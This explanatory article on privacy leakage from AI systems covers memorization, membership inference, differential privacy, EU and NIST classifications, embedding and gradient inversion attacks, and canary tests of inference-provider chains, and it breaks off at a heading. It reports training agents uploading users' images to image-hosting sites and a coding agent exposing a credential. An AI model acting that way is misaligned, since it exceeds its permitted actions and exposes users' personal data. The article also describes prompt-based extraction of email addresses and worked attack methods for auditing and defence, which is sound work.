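# Privacy leakage from AI systems: how training data is exposed, measured and protected

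## What a privacy leak is, and in what sense it is a failure of robustness

A privacy leak in an AI system is the disclosure, by attack or by accident, of personal data to someone who should not have it. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. AI systems can leak this data in more ways than an ordinary database can. Developers gather personal data into training files and run long computations over them, and the resulting model may still contain pieces of the data after every copy of the files has been deleted.

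Concern about privacy leaks predates chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to Dinur and Nissim, who showed how to recover individual users' data from released statistics. The US Census Bureau later studied the same risk in its own data and, as a result, adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one record. Language models widen the problem because developers train them on text from across the internet and then let the public query them.

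Engineers, auditors and lawmakers disagree about what kind of failure a leak is. Some classify it as a lack of robustness, where robustness is roughly a system's ability to hold up under difficulty. Others classify it as a security problem, and still others treat privacy as a separate category. The choice affects who tests for leaks and which leaks are counted.

### How a model comes to hold a single record

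A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, software feeds the model a passage and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability that the model gives to each actual next token. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all the tokens. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then often on a smaller, more specific set (fine-tuning).

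Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes so that the model can draft letters. One note, about an invented patient, contains the sentence "Ines Halvorsen, born 12 March 1968, has hepatitis C." The word "born" is easy to predict because it follows a name and a comma in many notes, but nothing in the other patients' notes indicates which illness goes with this name. As an illustration, a model that has learned only general patterns might give "hepatitis" a probability of 0.001 at that point, for a loss of 6.9. If its parameters come to link the name with the illness, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss 0.1. Learning a useful regularity and learning a private fact both lower the loss, and training has no separate mechanism for telling them apart.

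Memorization means that a model has encoded a specific training record. Its sign is that the model gives the record an unusually high probability that general predictability does not explain. For example, a model can complete "the patient denies chest" with "pain" without having memorized any patient's record, because the phrase is predictable. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a legal paper that draws on the technical literature, memorization or its detection is more likely with rare or unique sequences, duplicated examples, larger models, and longer prompts.

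Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a learner has to memorize some training labels to get close to the lowest achievable error. They also cite a next-symbol prediction task, built by Brown and colleagues, on which high accuracy requires memorization. Some of what a model memorizes therefore contributes to its performance, so developers should not expect ordinary improvements in training to remove the problem.

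### Four ways to disclose one patient's record

Halvorsen's diagnosis can leak without any model being involved, for example if someone leaves the fine-tuning file in a storage folder that anyone with the link can open. The defenses against an exposed file are familiar ones, such as access control and encryption. They leave a gap during training because, as Wei and Liu (2024) point out in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, computers usually work on data in unencrypted form in memory. Wei and Liu also describe attacks on federated learning, in which several hospitals would keep their notes on their own systems and send only model updates to a central server. An attacker who obtains the updates can recover private data from them. Protecting the files and the computation also doesn't stop the finished model from revealing private data later.

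Even if the hospital guards its files perfectly, a model trained on them may reproduce their text. For example, a user could type "Ines Halvorsen, born 12 March 1968, has" and the model could complete the sentence from her record. Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting a model to reproduce a memorized training record, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it works better the more information the attacker already has. According to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), most existing tests of clinical language models check whether a model reproduces text verbatim or reveals that a record was in its training data, and they mainly assume that the attacker already holds part of the patient's note. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about the risk from a stranger who has only a name than about the risk from a colleague who has a fragment of the chart.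 A leak can also happen without an attacker, since a doctor who asks for a sample letter may receive one with a real patient in it.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. It discloses less than extracting the text itself, but it can be just as damaging. The attacker already has the record, or something close to it, and compares how confidently the model predicts it with how confidently the model predicts records that were not in its training data. The result is only a statistical yes or no. But if a hospital trained the model on its own notes, a yes means that the person in the record was a patient there. If the hospital used only notes from its hepatitis clinic, a yes also reveals the diagnosis.

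Revealed membership and reproduced text are separate problems, and a defense against the first may not prevent the second. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that a limit on membership inference restricts what an attacker can conclude about the training set, but a model can still print a string for reasons unrelated to the private copy. If Halvorsen once wrote about her illness on a public web page that was in the pre-training data, the hospital's model could print her diagnosis even if the hospital's note had contributed nothing.

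Someone can also use a model to infer personal attributes that nobody disclosed. An attacker who knows part of Halvorsen's training record, such as her age and ward, might use the model to infer her illness. This kind of inference can also work when her record isn't in the training data. Someone could paste in an email in which she mentions taking sofosbuvir, a drug that doctors prescribe for hepatitis C, and ask what is wrong with her. A model could answer using what it learned from general medical text. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred people's age, location and occupation from similar indirect clues. KC and colleagues add that inference is hard to separate from a model's ability to generalize, which also makes it harder to prove.

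In machine learning, "data leakage" also has a meaning largely unrelated to privacy. It refers to a model having access during training to information it would not have in real use, typically because test examples got into the training data. A developer who puts some of Halvorsen's X-rays in the training set and the rest in the test set has this kind of leakage. The test score comes out too high because the model has partly learned to recognize her, but nobody has disclosed anything about her.

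### Two meanings of robustness

Engineers usually call a model robust if it behaves steadily when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Wei and Liu define a robust model as one whose predictions stay accurate when input variables or assumptions change unexpectedly, and they suggest testing this by adding noise to the test data. We call this input robustness.

Some leaks are straightforward failures of input robustness. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, gives an example in its grading of published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The benchmark placed email addresses in the text the model was working from, then tried to extract them. The model disclosed none in response to a plain request. When the prompt also contained one example of a model disclosing such an address, the disclosure rate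 rose to 51%, and with three examples it rose to 84%. The model is old, so its scores are no guide to current systems, and the addresses came from the conversation rather than from training data. The pattern still matters for testing, because a tester who tried only plain requests would have passed the model, and one who averaged the three conditions would have reported 45%, which is not close to the rate in the first or third condition and does not show how much the rate depended on the prompt.

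But a model can be robust to unusual inputs and still leak private data. A model that gives Halvorsen's diagnosis to everyone who asks is behaving consistently. Membership inference doesn't need unusual inputs either, since the attacker can submit a normal discharge note and read the model's confidence. Testing accuracy on noisy inputs would detect neither problem.

Learning theorists often use "robust" in another sense. They call a training procedure robust, or stable, if its result hardly changes when one record in the training data changes. This property, which we will call training stability, is much more closely connected with privacy. If the hospital would have ended up with practically the same model without Halvorsen's note, nobody can learn much about her note from the model.

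Differential privacy makes this exact. Let M be the whole training procedure, including its random choices. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible outcomes, for instance all the trained models that complete Halvorsen's sentence correctly. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every S. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number δ (delta) allows a small extra amount on top, which Vassilev and colleagues interpret as the probability of an accidental leak beyond what ε permits.

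Suppose δ = 0 and, without Halvorsen's note, there is a 10% chance of getting a model that completes her sentence correctly. With ε = 0.1, adding her note can multiply that chance by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, which raises it to 11.1%. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.718 and the maximum is 27.2%. The same guarantee limits membership inference. If a fair coin decides whether her note goes in, an attacker who examines the finished model can guess correctly whether it did with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, hardly better than chance, and 73.1% for ε = 1.

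The guarantee covers one record, and a patient may have several. If Halvorsen has ten notes in the file, removing each one can change a probability by a factor of up to e^0.1, so removing all ten can change it by up to (e^0.1)^10, or e^1. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 per note is therefore a guarantee of only ε = 1 for her. Nothing that anyone computes from the trained model, including its answers to questions, can weaken the guarantee.

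The size of ε matters more than whether a system is labelled differentially private. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 census release used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is roughly 330 million. Taken alone, a bound that high rules out almost nothing. The actual leakage may be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring leakage experimentally as well as analysing it theoretically. The standard way to obtain this kind of guarantee for neural networks is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence during training and adds noise.

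A leak can be a failure of robustness, but the sense depends on the leak. If a model reproduces a sentence that it could only have got from Halvorsen's note, or its confidence reveals that the note was in the file, the training procedure was unstable, because one record made a detectable difference. But an odd record can also shift a model noticeably without anyone being able to recover the record from it. An exposed file involves no failure of robustness in either sense. Guessing hepatitis C from sofosbuvir doesn't either, because a model retrained without her note would make the same guess. A differentially private model could make it too. The inequality does limit the effect of a single planted record, which is one reason researchers study privacy together with defenses against data poisoning, the insertion of records meant to change a model's behavior.

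### Where laws and frameworks file it

The European Union's AI Act covers leakage in Article 15, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", which applies to systems classed as high-risk based on their intended purpose and potential for harm. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15* as of April 2026, paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", which may be achieved through backups and fail-safe plans. Leakage appears only in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, which calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks or model flaws".

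The obligations for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The paragraphs of Article 15 do not make privacy a part of robustness, although the joint heading can suggest that they do and people sometimes cite the article that way. Privacy leakage fits only partly even under cybersecurity, because the opening sentence of paragraph 5 concerns outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and someone who reads out a patient's record alters none of these. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the leakage of personal data with seven external frameworks and found only a "narrow match" with Article 15(5), but exact matches with four of the others.

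NIST comes closer to putting privacy inside robustness. Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to withstand "security and privacy challenges", and they sort attacks by the attacker's goal: breaking availability, violating integrity, or compromising privacy. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on use. Their privacy category includes the theft of a model's weights, even when no personal data is involved. It also leaves out some privacy leaks, because the taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and they exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

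*AI Privacy*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), lists privacy and robustness as separate principles among six. Privacy means handling personal data carefully and protecting it against leakage, while robustness means performing adequately in challenging circumstances. Protection against adversaries belongs to a third principle, safety. Wei and Liu also treat robustness and privacy as separate pillars, and their list of threats suggests why. Most of the attacks they list under robustness cause wrong classifications, while those under privacy disclose information, even though the model's predictions may be entirely correct.

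Treating leakage as an attack makes testers think like attackers. They have to specify who is asking, what that person already knows, and whether they can see only the model's answers or also its parameters. A privacy review on paper would never produce a result like the jump from 0% to 84% in the Eticas example. The case of the doctor who asks for a sample letter and receives Halvorsen's diagnosis supports having a separate principle for privacy. No one attacked anything, so the leak is outside the scope of NIST's scheme. Under Article 15 it is at best a "model flaw" or an internal error, while under GovTech's principle it is clearly a privacy failure. Data protection law may apply however engineers classify the leak.

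In a hospital, the choice of team to handle leakage affects what gets tested and what counts as an incident. A robustness team will probably measure accuracy on distorted inputs, and its usual remedies can make leakage worse, since each backup of the training file is another file that could be exposed. A security team will run hostile prompts but may close the ticket when it finds no intruder. A privacy office will take accidental leaks seriously but may have no one who can run a membership test. It seems better to combine the security team's methods with the privacy office's definition of an incident. Severity thresholds can also depend on where the data came from. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give their worst severity rating when a model reproduces memorized personal data in 30% of trials, but only at 60% when the data came from the conversation, because a user who typed something in has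 some awareness of the exposure and a person in the training data has none. They describe these figures as a first calibration and add that in regulated settings a single demonstrated leak may justify a higher rating.

### Harm without an obvious disclosure

All of these schemes depend on identifying a moment when data reaches the wrong person. KC and colleagues object that much of the harm has no such moment. They call this compositional privacy harm and give three conditions for it: each step in a chain is lawful on its own, each is necessary for the outcome, and the outcome breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information. The last condition comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its original context, not on whether it is secret.

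In one example, a cancer survivor, X, is legally allowed not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. X turns on a chatbot's memory feature and tells it about a fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk. A reviewer who examined any single step would find nothing wrong with it, unlike a case involving two systems with weak security, where inspecting each system would reveal its weakness.

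The paper is a legal argument without experiments, and its example depends on every step being lawful. The obvious objection is that reusing a confession of fear in an insurance form already breaches the rule that companies may process data only for compatible purposes. KC and colleagues answer that a declared purpose as broad as "personalised assistance" would cover this reuse. That is debatable, but even if they are wrong, someone would have to reconstruct the chain of steps to discover the breach.

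Measurements suggest that checks for direct disclosure miss many privacy leaks. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five current models as personalized assistants that handle routine messages, and measured how often a reply stated a sensitive attribute of the user and how often the recipient could infer one. Even with a single guess per reply, inference was on average 16.8 percentage points more frequent than direct disclosure. Instructions to protect privacy reduced both. In a further test with varying levels of reasoning effort, those instructions brought direct disclosure to zero at every level, but the rate of successful inference stayed between 21.0% and 24.8%. *Position* (2025) found that 92% of the papers it counted concern memorized training data or the protection of chats against direct leakage, while less than 8% deal with inference, aggregation and leaks through agents combined.

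How broadly to define "leak" is less clear. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) argues that a stored memory has escaped its context if it shapes the output of a task to which it is irrelevant, whether or not an adversary can read what the memory contained. This definition depends heavily on what counts as irrelevant. An assistant that remembers a user's wheelchair and suggests a step-free route is doing what the user wanted, but a test that only detects the memory's influence cannot distinguish this from the insurance case. Letting a recipient guess, as *InferPriv* does, at least ties the measurement to something that another person learns. A hospital could run that test on its own letter-drafting tool, but not on a chain like X's, where the chatbot company never sees the insurer's decision and the insurer never sees the chat.

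## Tracing where personal data can escape, from collection to use

A hospital that fine-tunes a letter-drafting model on its discharge notes soon has many more copies of those notes than its records office knows about. The note for one patient, Ines Halvorsen, might be in the data team's export from the records system, a cleaned copy of that export, the backups of both, a search index and the memory of the training machines. Once doctors start using the tool, their prompts may also send parts of her chart through companies unknown to the hospital. If her diagnosis then turns up somewhere it shouldn't, memorization by the model is only one possible explanation, and usually not the easiest to check.

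It helps to follow the data from collection to use and ask, for each copy, who can read it, how it could leak, and what record or test would show that it had leaked.

### Collection

The hospital can document its own export fairly easily by recording the query, the date, the number of patients and any exclusions. It has no such record of the data used to train the pre-trained model it starts from. Developers of those models rely heavily on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and publishes the archives for anyone to download.

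Audits of such collections find a lot of personal data. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, contains 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl's 2014 to 2022 archives. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited about 0.1% of it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports, driver's licenses, birth certificates and credit cards. They also found more than 800 résumés and cover letters that they could tie to real people through LinkedIn and other web searches. Some résumés gave the applicant's disability status or the birth dates of dependents.

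The auditors counted only what they could confirm, leaving out documents that were too unclear to check or that they had no time for. They estimated that hundreds of millions of images in the whole collection contain identifying information, including faces. CommonPool's makers had run software to detect and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed about 102 million, and blurring a face doesn't remove the person's name from the caption.

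Truffle Security, which makes software for finding exposed credentials, did a similar search of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive in early 2025. Its scanner looks for strings formatted like passwords or API keys (codes that let one program use another company's service) and tests whether each one still works. According to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*, roughly 12,000 did. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Models are more likely to memorize strings that are duplicated in this way.

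Truffle's search doesn't show that any particular model learned these keys, since developers filter Common Crawl before they train on it. A key isn't always personal data either, though a working key to a mailing service may give access to a customer list. The search is useful to an assessor mainly because its hits are verified. A program can test a password by logging in, but no service can confirm whether a sentence about hepatitis describes a real patient. A leaked key can also be cancelled by its owner, unlike a personal detail such as Halvorsen's date of birth.

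Someone has to read a sample to check ordinary prose for personal data, but a clean sample is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Suppose the hospital's data team reads 3,000 randomly chosen notes from its cleaned file and finds no names. If a share p of all the notes still contained a name, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean ones would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 0.1%. So a file of a million notes could still contain about 1,000 that name a patient. The team should also search the whole file for known patterns, such as dates of birth and record numbers, but that search will miss any personal data that doesn't fit a pattern.

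### Storage

Attackers can exploit many storage leaks without any knowledge of AI. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes how Vyro AI, which makes the apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx, left a log database unprotected on the internet in 2025. The database contained 116 GB of live logs, including users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in. An attacker could have used a stolen token to take over an account and read its whole chat history.

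Keeping logs for only a short time limits what someone can steal from an exposed database at once, but does little against repeated copying. Vyro's database kept only about two to seven days of logs. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server in mid-February, and Cybernews' researchers found it on 22 April. Anyone who copied the logs every other day between those dates would have had more than two months of them.

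The same kind of mistake happens in cloud storage. In 2026 an open bucket, a cloud folder that outsiders can read, turned up at 302.ai, a platform that sells access to AI models. In 2023 the security company Wiz reported that AI researchers at Microsoft had published a link meant to share some image-recognition models, but it opened the entire storage account and exposed 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models other people were downloading.

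To find such openings, an assessor first needs a list of the systems that face the internet, and an organization's internal list is often incomplete. Certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the encryption certificates that websites obtain, can help fill the gaps because they include host names. A team from the security company Intruder used these logs to assemble a list of just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed AI services (The Hacker News, 2026). Exposed services don't necessarily leak data, so this is a count of places to check. A hospital can search the same logs for its own domain names, then try to open every address and storage folder it finds from a computer outside its network, without logging in.

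That test shows whether a file is open today. The access log can show whether someone has already taken it, but only if somebody turned logging on before the exposure and has kept the log since.

### Stored embeddings

The letter-drafting tool might also look up similar past notes before it writes. The hospital would first split its notes into passages and use a separate model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The hospital would then store the embeddings in a database that the tool can search. Because a list like 0.013, −0.207, 0.094 means nothing to a reader, a project team may be tempted to treat the database as anonymous and protect it less than the notes.

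*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who has a stolen embedding and can run the embedding model that produced it can often reconstruct the original text. One trained model makes a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding, and a second trained model uses the difference to propose a better guess. After enough rounds, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. On short clinical notes, in which other researchers had replaced blacked-out names with invented ones, it recovered only about a quarter of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

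The clinical result is more relevant here. An assessor who counted only perfectly reconstructed notes would report a moderate leak, even though the attacker identified nearly all the patients. Exact recovery also becomes harder as passages get longer, so exact matches are an even worse measure for a hospital whose passages are a few hundred words long.

An attacker who already suspects a fact may be able to check it without reconstructing any text. He can embed "Ines Halvorsen has hepatitis C" along with twenty versions that name other illnesses, and see which comes closest to an embedding in the database. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) weaken one possible defense, which is to keep the name of the hospital's embedding model secret. They translated embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one without any matching pairs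 of text to learn from, and then inferred sensitive facts about the documents.

Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings made their attack fail most of the time, while searches worked almost as well as before. But an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

Many of these databases store the original passage next to its embedding so that the tool can display it. The hospital should check for this first, since it takes only a minute. If the database doesn't store the text, the hospital can embed a few hundred invented notes, run a published inversion method on the embeddings, and count how many names and diagnoses it recovers.

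### Shared gradients

In each round of federated learning, the central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital computes how the parameters should change to fit its own patients better and sends back only those changes. To do this, it calculates a gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes slightly. The earlier observation that private data can be recovered from such updates has a short proof for the simplest case.

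Consider one linear layer of the model. It takes a list of inputs x, multiplies it by a table of weights W and adds a list of biases b, so that its outputs are z = Wx + b. Written out for output number i,

z_i = W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + … + b_i

Let δ_i stand for how fast the loss L changes when z_i changes. Raising the weight W_ij by a tiny amount raises z_i by x_j times that amount, and raising the bias b_i raises z_i by exactly that amount. By the chain rule,

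∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i·x_j and ∂L/∂b_i = δ_i

or, for the whole layer at once, ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ and ∂L/∂b = δ. Each row of the weight gradient is the patient's data multiplied by a single number, and the bias gradient contains that number. Dividing the row by it gives back x, provided the number isn't zero.

Suppose Halvorsen's input is x = (5.8, 1, 0), where 5.8 is her age in decades, 1 means she has hepatitis C and 0 means she doesn't smoke. Let the rows of W be (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.42, 0.2), and let both biases be zero. The outputs are 2.9 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.0 and 0.58 + 0.42 + 0 = 1.0. If the correct outputs are 2.5 and 1.0 and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, then δ = (0.5, 0).

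The hospital sends the server these gradients:

| | Age | Hepatitis C | Smoker | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is useless to an attacker because the model's answer there was already right. Dividing the first row by its bias entry gives 2.9/0.5 = 5.8, 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0/0.5 = 0, which is Halvorsen's record. The server used neither the weights nor the correct outputs. The same division works if the hospital sends the change in its parameters after one ordinary training step instead of the gradient, because the step size multiplies both numbers and cancels.

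*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that this works for the input to any such layer, whatever the rest of the network looks like. If the layer comes first, its input is the raw data. Where division isn't possible, an attacker can search for data that would produce the same gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) started from random data and adjusted it until its gradient matched the real one, recovering both images and text.

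A language model's gradients can reveal which words the hospital's notes contain, though not their order, even without a search. The model first looks up a row of numbers in a table for each token. Unless it uses the same table again to produce its output, only the rows for tokens in the notes get a non-zero gradient.

#### Larger batches

Hospitals would normally average the gradients of many patients before sending them. If a second patient has input (3.0, 0, 1) and errors δ = (1.5, −1), the averaged first row becomes (3.7, 0.25, 0.75) and its bias entry becomes 1.0, so the division returns the same three values. The hepatitis C value of 0.25 matches neither patient, since a real record would have 0 or 1. The server has recovered a blend of the two patients, weighted by their errors. With hundreds of patients, such a blend would usually reveal little about any one of them.

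In the second row, Halvorsen's error was zero, so only the other patient contributed. The averaged row is (−1.5, 0, −0.5) and its bias entry is −0.5. Dividing the row by the bias entry gives (3.0, 0, 1), the other patient's exact record. Averaging protects someone only in rows where other people also have non-zero errors. Real layers have thousands of rows, and common designs switch many of them off for any given input, so some rows may be active for only one patient by chance.

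A dishonest server can cause this by altering the weights it sends out so that many rows respond to only one example in a batch. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) used this method on batches of 100 images and reconstructed more than half of the images perfectly. The hospital's software would not detect the attack, because it would be computing ordinary gradients on the model it received.

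#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Halvorsen and the second patient are at different hospitals, the first bias entries in the hospitals' updates are 0.5 and 1.5, and the agreed number is 40. The server receives 40.5 and −38.5, neither of which reveals the original entry, and adds them to get the correct total of 2.0.

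To the server, this is the same as one larger batch and has the same weakness. The second row of the total still comes from one patient, so the server can recover that patient's record, although it no longer knows which hospital the record came from. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed how a server can remove that uncertainty too. It sends the target a normal model and everyone else a model that produces gradients of zero, so the total equals the target's own update.

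An assessor should therefore ask what the smallest batch size and number of participants are in any round, and whether participants can verify that they all received the same model. The division test is a few lines of code. A hospital can run it on its updates before sending them and, unlike the server, compare the results with its own patients' records.

### Training runs with access to tools

Developers now train some models as agents that can run programs, open web pages and upload files during training. An agent that can read personal data while it works can also send that data elsewhere, so an assessor can no longer treat every training run as a closed calculation that turns data into parameters.

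In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had identified 53 cases in which its agents had posted images from its training data to image-hosting sites, Scripps News reports. The images had come from ChatGPT users. The agents posted them as unlisted links, which do not appear in a site's public listings but open for anyone who has the address. OpenAI said most of the images were down and that it was pressing the hosts to remove the rest.

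OpenAI also said that it strips metadata, names and contact details from user data before training, which should make the images hard to trace. But removing the metadata from a photo of a passport leaves the details on the passport visible, and OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. The figure of 53 counts only what the company had found while it was still working out the full extent of its agents' activity.

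These images leaked without an attack, and the leak did not depend on what a trained model had memorized. Differential privacy would not have prevented it, because its guarantee covers only the results of training, not a process that can open the original file and upload it.

The relevant record is a log of everything that leaves the training environment, including the contents of uploads, because a log of destinations alone would record a visit to an image host but not whose image was sent there. As a test, the hospital can put an invented patient's scan among the training files and try to send it out from inside the environment by every route the agent's tools offer. It should also ask whether the agent needs real notes at all, because invented ones may work equally well for teaching a model to use a letter template.

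### Use

Once the tool is running, the prompts contain personal data. A doctor who asks for a letter about Halvorsen sends her diagnosis to whoever runs the model, and the request may pass through several companies on the way. A hospital might buy access through a router, such as OpenRouter, a large one. Routers accept requests in one format and forward them to inference providers, the companies that run the models. A provider may pass the request to a reseller or to the model's developer, and each of these companies can read the prompt.

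HD Moore and his team at the security company Dragos tested these chains and found three provider breaches, prompt theft and ignored retention settings (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

#### How the canaries worked

Between July and November 2026 the team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained canaries, here meaning secrets that existed nowhere else. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists web addresses, host names, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys belonged to an empty account, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains, so a thief could try them without reaching anything of value, and each attempt told the researchers which prompt someone had read. (Auditors also plant canaries in training data, to find out whether a model has memorized them.)

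The design depends on using each secret only once. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, each secret went into a single request to a single provider. The team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secret. If only prompts sent through one reseller lead to break-in attempts, the model and the wording of the prompt can't be the cause.

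The researchers tried to identify the systems on each route by studying error messages that had passed through several systems and watching which computers fetched images. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system the researchers could not identify. A hospital might therefore be unable to get a complete list of the companies handling its prompts.

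#### Breached providers

Attackers broke into at least three inference providers. Cornelißen reports that none knew until Dragos contacted them, and that the earliest intrusion dated from mid-July. In the largest case, someone took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some of them within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. UA.News adds that the attackers searched for stored files and passwords and tried to create new users to keep their access.

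Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concluded from this that the attackers were copying traffic at the point where it entered the provider's systems. No safeguard inside the model, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers, could have prevented the theft.

According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the attackers almost certainly also copied the real customers' requests that traveled alongside the canaries. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure whether they did.

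#### Resellers and retention settings

Cybernews reports that several companies reselling through an inference marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging functions, without a break-in. According to UA.News, some of the data reached people who then used the planted credentials.

The findings about zero data retention (ZDR), a setting under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them, may prove the most disputed. Between July and October, a Chinese AI laboratory's computers opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests that the team sent to the laboratory's models. For requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. Prompts sent to some American providers that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits.

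A visit to a link doesn't prove that the prompt containing it was stored, because software may fetch linked pages while preparing an answer, and the company could delete the prompt a second later. Timing helps to distinguish the two cases. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the team sent it, and that several devices opened afterwards. Cybernews mentions another that ended up in a company's internal chat. Somebody had evidently kept those prompts, or at least the links in them. It would be useful to know what share of the ZDR visits came that late.

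Moore explains that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The company that receives the setting may respect it but still forward the prompt to another company that hasn't agreed to it. Even a provider that follows its own retention policy may keep some data. DigitalOcean, a hosting company, notes in its documentation that Anthropic's zero-retention policy makes exceptions for legal requirements and malicious use, and that certain OpenAI endpoints may still store limited application state.

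#### What the providers reported

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers.

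OpenRouter didn't name the three providers it removed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but OpenRouter lists those companies only as having published incident notices. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that nothing ties the notices to the removals.

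The notices themselves, as ENTER.CO summarises them, describe quite different failures:

- At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- At Novita, a routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November.

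Deleting old prompts would have reduced the first leak but not the second, which took data as it arrived. Novita's case had no intruder, so a security team could have looked for one for five months and found nothing. Only a check on where requests went would have caught it. OpenRouter says it is now verifying network paths and adapting Dragos's method for continuous use.

#### What the experiment cannot show

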